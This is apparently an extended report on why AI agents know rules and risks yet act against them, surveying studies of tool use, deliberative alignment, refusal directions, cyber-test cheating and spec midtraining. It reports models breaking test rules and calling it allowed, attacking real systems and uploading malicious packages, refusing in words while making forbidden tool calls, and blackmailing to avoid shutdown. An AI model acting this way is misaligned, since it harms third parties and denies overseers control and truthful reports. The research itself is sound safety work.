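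Retrieval solved the codebook task and a reversal task when the system put a relevant training document into the prompt before each question, along with some irrelevant ones. But the models had to learn to use retrieved text. Without training examples in which one part of a document helped with another, they scored only about 12% on reversals and 6% on codebooks. The researchers also guaranteed that a useful document was present ("oracle" retrieval), whereas a real system has to search for one. If nothing in a clean-up task suggests looking for the deletion policy, the search fails for the same reason that recall does. Even with guaranteed retrieval, an agent in a maze task was far worse at reaching objects it had often passed but never been sent to than at reaching familiar goals.

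### Knowing that a tool is needed

Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent has to turn what it recalls into an action. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured recall and action separately on 1,076 tasks. Some tasks needed outside tools for every step, such as looking up live data. Some needed no tools, such as translating a text, and others mixed both kinds of step. The researchers first asked each model which tools a task required, without letting it start. In a separate run, they gave it the task and recorded which tools it used.

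The reported gap is the share of tasks where a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that needed tools throughout, Qwen3-235B without reasoning had a gap of 43.87 − 1.29 = 42.58 points. It usually judged correctly that it needed a tool, but often failed to use the right one. The reasoning version had a gap of 1.96 points and completed 98% of the tasks correctly, compared with 64% without reasoning.

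That is the best result in the study, but it did not hold for every model or every kind of task. The table shows how often a model judged correctly but acted wrongly.

| Model | Tools needed throughout | Mixed | No tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 43.9% | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 4.3% | 4.2% | 19.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 10.3% | 0.8% | 23.1% |
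| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 6.1% | 13.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 45.5% | 33.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 20.7% | 73.6% | 38.9% |

DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length but still had a gap of 44.51 points where tools were needed throughout. The low Qwen figures for mixed tasks are not a sign of good performance, because both versions got both the judgement and the action wrong at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 judged those tasks far better, so more of its errors were failures to act on a correct judgement.

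Reasoning helped least when the right action was to use no tool. The reasoning version of Qwen recognised more often that it needed no tool, but its accuracy in choosing tools on these tasks fell from 45% to 19%. Unnecessary tool calls are mostly just wasteful, and this version still completed 93% of the tasks correctly. The two versions may also differ in more than reasoning. Even so, a rule against deleting records requires an agent to hold back, so the last column is a better guide than the first to how reasoning would affect compliance. Written reasoning also narrowed the belief-action gap in Okcu and colleagues' grid world, but did not close it.

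### Training a model to recall a policy

A developer can train a model to bring up the relevant rule instead of hoping that general reasoning will do so. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series of reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the text of the relevant safety policy, and collect answers whose reasoning refers to the policy.
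3. Remove the policy from the prompts, keep the best examples, and finetune the model on them.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, in which a second model that can read the policy scores the answers.

In the third step, which matters most here, the finetuned model receives a request without the policy and has to produce reasoning that draws on it, so it must recall the policy from its weights. Each example also starts with a situation and leads to a rule, which is the order the model will need later.

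In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded request for an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, notes the user's wish to hide from the police, and checks this against the policy on helping with wrongdoing. It then refuses.

OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and that it also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both is harder than improving on one, because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything. But OpenAI compared whole models, so the results can't separate the effect of recalling the policy from that of reasoning in general. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi noted that people had designed the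 jailbreaks for models without this training, and expected new ones aimed at the reasoning itself.

A later test on small open models was less encouraging. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used larger reasoning models to write the policy-based examples and trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful answers, often accompanied by safety reasoning. The training made safe answers more likely but did not guarantee them. For many of the prompts that produced a harmful answer, more than half of eight new attempts were safe.

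The trained model's activations also tended to be closer to the original model's at the end of a harmful answer than at the end of a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among eight answers, taking the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. Across 42 pairings of large and small models, this cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, but somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Choosing at random brought no real improvement. Small models that copy another model's reasoning may well retain more of their old behaviour than o1 did, so the result is a warning about the method but doesn't measure how OpenAI's models behave.

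### When the rule comes up too late or not at all

Written recall can only help with a rule that the model thinks to write down. Deliberative alignment trains this habit on requests already sorted into safety categories, many of which look suspicious. A request to free up disk space looks harmless, and an agent could reason for a page about which folders are largest without mentioning the danger of the deletion command. Longer reasoning gives the rule more chances to come up, but evidence from trivia questions suggests that models don't search their memory as well as they could unless something prompts them to.

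The model may also have settled on an action before it starts to write. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe that could sometimes predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model's written reasoning often justified the new choice.

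Other tasks show a different pattern. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decline to act, a probe did little better than reading the text alone for the first three quarters of the reasoning. Its AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds that a probe may detect the option a model is about to mention instead of the one it will finally choose. In two model families, the probe's readings matched the upcoming mention better than the final choice, though in another setting they mainly tracked the final answer.

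The objection weakens the probe results more than the steering results, because pushing the activations changed what the models did. An early leaning can also be reversed, and Okcu and colleagues could often reverse a move by adding one sentence to the reasoning. A rule that appears early enough may do the same, but if the model already leans towards deleting the files, it may instead produce reasons why the rule does not apply.

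A model can recall a rule perfectly and still fail to follow it. Gemma 2 27B worked out the best button in the slot-machine task and then usually pressed another. Pathmanathan and Huang's small models wrote about safety and then gave harmful answers. Thezvi argues that deliberation helps a model that already aims to follow the rules but makes mistakes in applying them. If the model has some other aim, better reasoning may serve that aim instead.

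### How much models solve without writing

Models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing out the steps. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this with mathematics problems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models in the test was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes to their architecture.

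This trend should make some of the failures in this section rarer, because a model that can carry out many steps silently is more likely to find a fact and then use it. It is weaker evidence about stored rules, because a mathematics problem includes what the solver has to work on and makes plain that there is something to work out, while the text of a clean-up task includes neither the rule nor any sign that one is needed. The trend also makes a silent transcript harder to interpret. An agent that holds back from deleting a table without mentioning the policy may have applied the policy internally or stopped for some unrelated reason.

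The practical step is to require the agent with the deletion policy to write two sentences before any command that deletes data, one stating what the command will remove and one stating which rules cover it. The first would record that "cr_07" holds customer records. The second would make the agent answer a direct question about the rules, so it would not have to recall them unprompted. Someone still has to decide in advance which commands trigger the requirement, and the agent still has to obey the rule it has just written.

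## Agents that know a risk and take it anyway

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared what models say about a risk with what they do when they can act. The studies found large gaps, though some of the measurements exaggerate them and the causes vary.

### The same risk as a question, a record and an action

Tang and colleagues built three tests from the same 328 situations. They ran agents on 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model imitates the responses of real tools, and kept runs in which an agent had done something risky. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help to free up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Nine models faced each situation in three forms:

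- As a question: the model read a short, general description of the situation and the action, and said whether there was a risk.
- As a record: the model read the run itself, including the user's instructions and the tools' responses, and answered the same question.
- As an action: the model took over the run just before the risky step. A language model scored what it did next from 0 to 3 for safety, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

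The table gives pass rates for seven of the models. The last two columns show how often they acted safely when the prompt included safety guidelines, and when a checker reviewed each proposed action.

| Model | Question | Record | Action | Action, with guidelines | Action, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
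| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across all nine models, the average pass rate was 78.2% for records and 13.3% for actions.

Every situation was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed both the question and the record tests. The general descriptions also nearly gave away the answer, since the phrase "without verifying their importance" states the fault. Because the researchers chose situations in which an agent had gone wrong, the 13.3% figure doesn't mean that agents take risks in 87% of ordinary tasks.

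The checker, a second copy of the same model, provides better evidence that the models could recognise the risks. It read the run and the proposed action and objected if it saw a danger, so that the agent could revise its plan. Across the eight models tested with a checker, the average pass rate was 14% for the plain agent, 45% with guidelines and 69% with the checker. All eight also scored higher for helpfulness with the checker than as plain agents, so the checker was not simply objecting to everything, which would have prevented the agents from completing their tasks. In tests on GPT-4o mini, a single round of criticism brought most of the benefit.

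Before judging an action, the checker received a general description of the run, much like those in the question test. In one run, an agent was about to share financial data. The checker flagged the range of dates when it worked from the raw record, but when it worked from the description, it flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

The gap between recognising a risk in a record and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models. Its correlation with scores on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, was −0.06. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it acts, yet it passed only 15.6% of the action tests. It improved more than any other model when the prompt included guidelines, which suggests that its reasoning helped mainly once something had raised the subject of safety. All of these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence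 about agents in late 2026.

### Refusing in words and acting through tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six newer models as agents in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each agent had four or five imitation tools, such as one for looking up patient records. For each field, the researchers wrote two legitimate requests and seven requests for things the agent should not do. Of those seven, two were direct and five used known kinds of manipulation. The researchers used fixed rules in software to decide whether a tool call was forbidden, so the main results did not depend on using another model as a judge.

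Each request was tested with three versions of the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. The first was neutral and told the agent to use its tools to help. The second added a reminder to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool. The third urged the agent to call every relevant tool before replying. Combined with repeated runs and other variations, these versions produced 17,420 results, 13,533 of them from harmful requests.

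The first figure in each table cell is the share of harmful requests for which the model made no forbidden call. The second is the share for which it made a forbidden call and also refused in words.

| Model | Neutral | Safety reminder | Urged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% / 2% | 95% / 1% | 74% / 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% / 21% | 73% / 7% | 16% / 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% / 4% | 57% / 5% | 24% / 8% |
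| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% / 4% | 38% / 7% | 50% / 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% / 8% | 64% / 6% | 25% / 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% / 7% | 60% / 4% | 15% / 8% |

When urged to use its tools, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the cases where it refused in words, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even with the safety reminder, the six models together produced 219 cases in which they refused in words but made a forbidden call anyway. Nearly half were in law, where terms such as "privilege" readily trigger a refusal.

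Much of Claude's lead comes from avoiding tools altogether. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Oddly, DeepSeek improved when urged to use tools, also because it then called them less often.

The researchers scored only the final message, written after all the tool calls had ended, although they describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous. A model may therefore have looked up a record, seen what it contained and declined to pass it on. In a third of the runs, software also blocked forbidden calls, so "I cannot access those records" could have been accurate. Under the neutral prompt, all six models were more likely to reveal personal data after a forbidden call than to refuse, so contradicting themselves was not their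 main failure.

Timing less easily explains cases in which a model's text conflicts with its tool calls. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" in its text while sending the real values, such as social security numbers, to a tool. *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) also reports that several leading models refused requests while proposing unsafe tool calls. Blocking the calls did not always stop the models from proposing more.

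Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking reduced leaks of personal data in all six models but had no detectable effect on whether a model attempted a forbidden call. The design made such an effect unlikely, because a model received no information about the block until after its first forbidden attempt, which already counted against it.

### Recognising harm and refusing it

Models show a similar gap in ordinary chat, without tools. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, gave models harmful requests in disguised forms. Llama 3.1 8B recognised every request in one set as harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 34% when it had to respond. On another set, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 84% and resisted 8%. The gap was no smaller for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which recognised 100% and resisted 21%. These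 figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't show how often the models would have labelled harmless requests as harmful.

Telling a model to judge the request before responding closed most of the gap. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of seven kinds of attack fell from 57% to 1%. Ding, Sun and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for responding in line with its own judgment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, mismatches between judgment and response fell from 68% to 1%, although the test used the same kinds of attack as the training.

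Research on activations suggests that models can recognise harm without refusing partly because they represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a refusal direction by taking the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations largely disabled refusal, while adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Following earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) distinguishes this direction from one that represents whether a request is harmful. In GPT-OSS, the harm direction clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.16, where 1 means the same direction.

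An attack could therefore weaken the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely intact. The low similarity doesn't prove that the two signals work independently, partly because the researchers measured them at different points in the text. In another model, OLMo-3, refusal drew on part of the harm signal.

### Breaking the rules of cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills by having them find a hidden string in a simulated computer system. The rules limit which systems the models may attack and which methods they may use. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to break these rules, though nobody had prompted it to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the scoring software for the answer.

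According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. They often admitted the action but described it as allowed, which AISI says may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its violations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model asked itself whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol once questioned whether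 using a particular interface would break the rules, then chose a different forbidden action.

### Evidence that the targets were real

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. None of the prompts listed which systems the models were allowed to attack. Anthropic also arranged an independent investigation by the evaluator METR.

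In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model described the internet as a simulation in its reasoning.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool responses from the run, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real system. The copies said yes for 79% of them. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the response as real after only 1% of its actions. It treated the response as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and didn't address whether it was real for the remaining 27%.

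The comparison favours the copies, because they were answering a direct question and had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Anthropic's experiments with edited records are more convincing. The company restarted the model just before it committed to uploading the package and added signs that the system was real. The share of continuations in which the model admitted the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using that route only when it was told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

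Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company when it found a real one with a nearly identical name, and it went on to download user records and delete an account. When Anthropic questioned it at various points in the attack, 89% of the time it identified the company as real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had permission to access the system.

Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took one only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

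### Four explanations

None of the usual explanations fits all of these results. The simplest is that the model did not recall the rule. Safety guidelines greatly improved the agents' behaviour in Tang and colleagues' tests, and a reminder to check for authorisation more than doubled GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call. We would expect both gains if the models had stored the rule but nothing in the task had prompted them to recall it, which is the problem that deliberative alignment tries to solve. But a model can also learn from guidelines what its operator wants, so they may lead it to give a rule more weight rather than help it recall the rule. Failed recall also can't explain the cases in which a model discussed a rule and then broke it.

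A model may instead recall a rule without recognising that it applies. This could explain why scores fell from nearly perfect on general descriptions to 78.2% on full records, and why the checker identified the problem with sharing financial data only after reading a summary. It also fits the case of Opus 4.7, which recognised that companies need to give permission but assumed that this one had. Repeating a rule the model already accepts would then add little. The model would need help classifying its situation, which the general descriptions provided.

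The model may also recall the rule and recognise that it applies, but still give priority to finishing the task. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to classify 254 unsafe runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it had acknowledged the risk before proceeding in 222 of them. They treat this classification as exploratory, partly because the keywords can also match ordinary legal terms. *Self-Guard* (2026) reports that safety prompts made reasoning models more aware of a risk but did not ensure that they refused. Strengthening the internal signal that those prompts activate narrowed the gap between awareness and refusal.

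Anthropic's experiments support this explanation more directly, because they changed one thing at a time. The company inserted a message into Mythos 5's run saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier, although the model could still read it. In another incident, an internal Anthropic model lost access to its assigned target and moved on to other people's systems. When the researchers reran that moment and gave the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns every time. Pressure to finish the task seems to have mattered more in these runs than ignorance of the rule.

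Tang and colleagues suggest that models also take known risks because developers have mostly taught them to be safe in conversation and not as agents. Cartagena and Teixeira propose that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training reaches only one of them well. The best evidence for this is GPT-5.2's tendency to withhold details from its text while sending them to a tool. However, the safety reminder reduced forbidden calls in all six models, so instructions can still affect tool calls even if the processes are partly separate. Even in plain chat, models recognise more harm than they refuse, so a lack of safety training as agents can't be the whole cause. Neither study looked inside a model or compared training on conversations with training on actions. Anthropic does report that it made a model's reasoning less biased by adding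 tasks that rewarded the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle.

### When the text doesn't show what is allowed

All four explanations assume that the agent could have worked out that its action was wrong. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that often it could not. When a chatbot writes instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text, so a model can learn to recognise it. The harm in an agent's action depends on what the user has authorised. If $\mathrm{auth}(a)$ is the authority that action $a$ uses and $A$ is the authority the user has granted, the agent has stayed within its limits only if

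$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \subseteq A$$

The command that deletes the table "cr_07" is the same whether or not a manager has approved the deletion. If the approval is recorded only in another system, the agent can't determine from its knowledge of deletion policies alone whether it may go ahead.

Li and Zhao conclude that training a model to refuse can't make its actions safe and may make them worse. They cite a study in which a model trained to resist malicious instructions carried out a hidden request to delete a user's account, while the original model refused. The request lacked the wording that the training had taught the model to associate with attacks. In another study they cite, leading models with no such training used only the authority they needed in fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. Broad tools were often easier to use because they required few or none of the details, such as a folder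 name, that narrow tools did. A test that records only whether the agent refused or completed the task would miss this use of excess authority, because the task succeeds with either kind of tool.

The argument fits the Opus 4.7 incident well. The rate at which the model accessed or attacked the company's site was almost the same with a registration record showing a long-established business (67%) as without one (69%). A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, nearly all of it read-only access, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. The model had lacked information about permission, and mostly acted on it once informed. Some forbidden calls in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests may have a similar cause, since the neutral prompt told agents to use their tools and gave no safety guidance, and the rules forbidding those calls were in software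 that the models could not see.

An operator can state in the prompt what the model is authorized to do, and users' requests often imply it, so Li and Zhao go too far when they say that this information is absent from what the model reads. *SkillScope* (2026) judges whether an action exceeds the authority conveyed by the user's request, so the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Missing information also can't explain the AISI cases in which a model considered a rule and then broke it, or the runs in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that a system might be real and carried on. Some actions, such as deleting every file on a computer, exceed almost any authority a user is likely to have granted.

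An agent can also ask itself who gave it permission before it acts, and stop if it finds no answer. Opus 4.7 questioned whose system it was attacking, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of reruns of key moments. But when Anthropic asked it who had given it permission and whether that covered a real company's system, it admitted every time that its actions were not allowed.

Li and Zhao propose a separate program that keeps a list of what the user has authorised and checks each action against it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes the same and adds that nothing an agent reads while it works should be able to extend the agent's permissions. Such a list is hard to write for an open-ended task, and Li and Zhao count this among the unsolved problems.

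An agent may also take more risks if it assumes that such a check exists. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would check whether the user had permission. The software blocked the calls in that run, but they would have succeeded in the runs without blocking.

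## Training on descriptions of good behaviour

Developers cannot demonstrate the right action for every situation an agent will meet, so several have begun to train models on documents that describe how the model behaves and why. They hope the model will work out what to do in situations no one has demonstrated. This requires the model to turn stored knowledge into action, which agents often fail to do.

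### A chatbot that answers in German

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a simple form of this step in *Taken out of context*. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They then asked the model in English how Pangolin would reply to questions such as "What's the weather like today?" The training data contained no replies from Pangolin, the prompt didn't mention German, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to use a fact from its training without being given that fact or asked for it in the prompt.

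The researchers first trained the model on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. It then imitated the chatbots correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference they attributed to noise in the scoring. When they instead had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots at work also helped, but only in combination with the paraphrases. Varied wording had similarly helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

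Even the smallest models learned to state what each chatbot did, but larger models were better at behaving that way themselves. The task was even harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two documents. The best model scored 9% on this version.

The descriptions also changed what a model learned from later training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B to write film reviews, with the reward

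$$R = \text{positive tone (0 to 1)} + 10 \times \text{(1 if the reply is in German, otherwise 0)}$$

A model trained on documents about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time, and its average reward reached 9.16. A second model, trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin, never learned to earn the bonus, and its average reward levelled off at about 0.95. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model produces at least occasionally, and the descriptions apparently led the first model to produce some replies in German.

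These results have two limits. GPT-3 could already write German, so the description only had to select an existing skill. The prompts also asked how a named chatbot would answer, whereas an agent has to recognise that a description applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, which he won't look for until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

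Training a model on a behaviour can also enable it to describe that behaviour. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained only on examples of insecure code could say that the code it writes is insecure. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced such self-descriptions with a very small change to a model's weights, and found that the self-descriptions relied on separate internal representations for different tasks. So when a model's description of itself matches its behaviour, the description may be a result of the behaviour rather than its cause.

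### Model spec midtraining

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents, called a Model Spec or a constitution, that set out how their models should behave. The usual way to teach such a document is to finetune the model on conversations that follow it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, add a stage before that:

1. Write a spec that explains both the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
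2. Generate a varied collection of documents that discuss the spec, and train the model to predict their text, as in synthetic document finetuning.
3. Finetune the model on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

The extra stage is meant to teach the model the reasons for the assistant's behaviour, which the training conversations can leave unclear. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie, for example, might like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained such cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then finetuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while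 the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Documents full of pro-American reasoning could have this effect without any help from the cheese. Li and colleagues report that the documents alone worked less well than the combination. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, checked this by repeating the experiment as closely as they could on six models. For each value, they calculated how much the two stages achieved together beyond what each achieved separately:

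$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese only}} - T_{\text{documents only}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Here $T$ measures how strongly the model shows the value. If the documents alone raised $T$ by 10 points, the cheese conversations alone by 5, and both together by 30, the result would be 15. The actual result was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in the other five. The Llama model showed the effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. Three of the six models were more pro-American after training on the documents alone than after training on both the documents and the cheese conversations. The cheese effect therefore seems to be real but unreliable, at least in small models.

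### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In the agentic misalignment tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may soon be replaced by another system, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user and involved no tools.

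Li and colleagues compared the full method with training on demonstrations that included written reasoning about the spec, modelled on the finetuning stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues later reran the tests on the released models. The table shows both groups' figures for how often the models took a harmful action, with Li and colleagues' figures first.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
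|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% / 67% | 54% / 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% / 48% | 14% / 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% / 3% | 7% / 11% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, the demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the harmful actions, and adding the documents lowered the rate only from 14% to 11% on the second measurement. On both models, training only on documents or only on demonstrations without reasoning worked much less well than the combination. But training on documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning.

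The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times less demonstration data to match its results without midtraining. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less without reasoning and 10 times less with it. At the largest scale, however, Qwen3 took close to zero harmful actions with or without the documents, as long as the demonstrations included reasoning. The test may have become too easy to show a difference, or midtraining may add little when a developer trains extensively on reasoning. The results come from one training run per point, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

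The agent tests in *model spec midtraining* used models that were already assistants, which limits what the results show about midtraining proper. In the online discussion under the paper, a team member explained that they chose these models to see whether the method would help finished products. A reader had worried that a model which already has an identity might treat such documents as a role its developers want it to play.

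In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted their safety policy to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons. An agent that has learned only "do not delete customer records" might argue that a table of old customers no longer counts. That argument is harder to make if the agent has also learned what the rule protects.

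### Demonstrations with reasons, and advice to other people

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. This supports Tang and colleagues' suggestion that models learn to be safe in conversation but not as agents. The models improved faster on scenario tests when tool definitions and more varied instructions were added to the same training conversations, even though the tools weren't needed.

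Kutasov and colleagues used tests that gave a model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. As a first remedy, they generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model declined to do harm, and finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those transcripts.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
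| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

To produce the transcripts with reasoning, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to take its role seriously and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets, but it explained why more often in the set with reasoning. Cutting every set to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. The instructions affected everything the model wrote, so the replies may have differed in more than the reasons they gave.

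The result from the advice data is more surprising, because the model in that data takes no actions and faces no dilemma of its own. In one conversation, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to cut more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and leaves the decision to the people responsible. A version of Claude wrote each reply and then revised it while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Training on unrevised replies gave a harmful action rate of 19%, barely better than no extra training. Much of the dataset's value therefore came from the work put into each reply, which its small size doesn't reflect.

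The researchers then generated imitation blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, along with stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many just portrayed difficult conversations. After training on these documents and some ordinary chat data, the models' blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and it fell further with larger collections of documents. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. The 19% can't be compared directly with the 3% from reasoned demonstrations, because the test and the starting models were different.

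### Memorising and internalising

To find out whether models had learned to recite a constitution without acting on it, Kutasov and colleagues compared many models trained on different collections of documents. The models that recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers concluded that the models had internalised the content to some extent.

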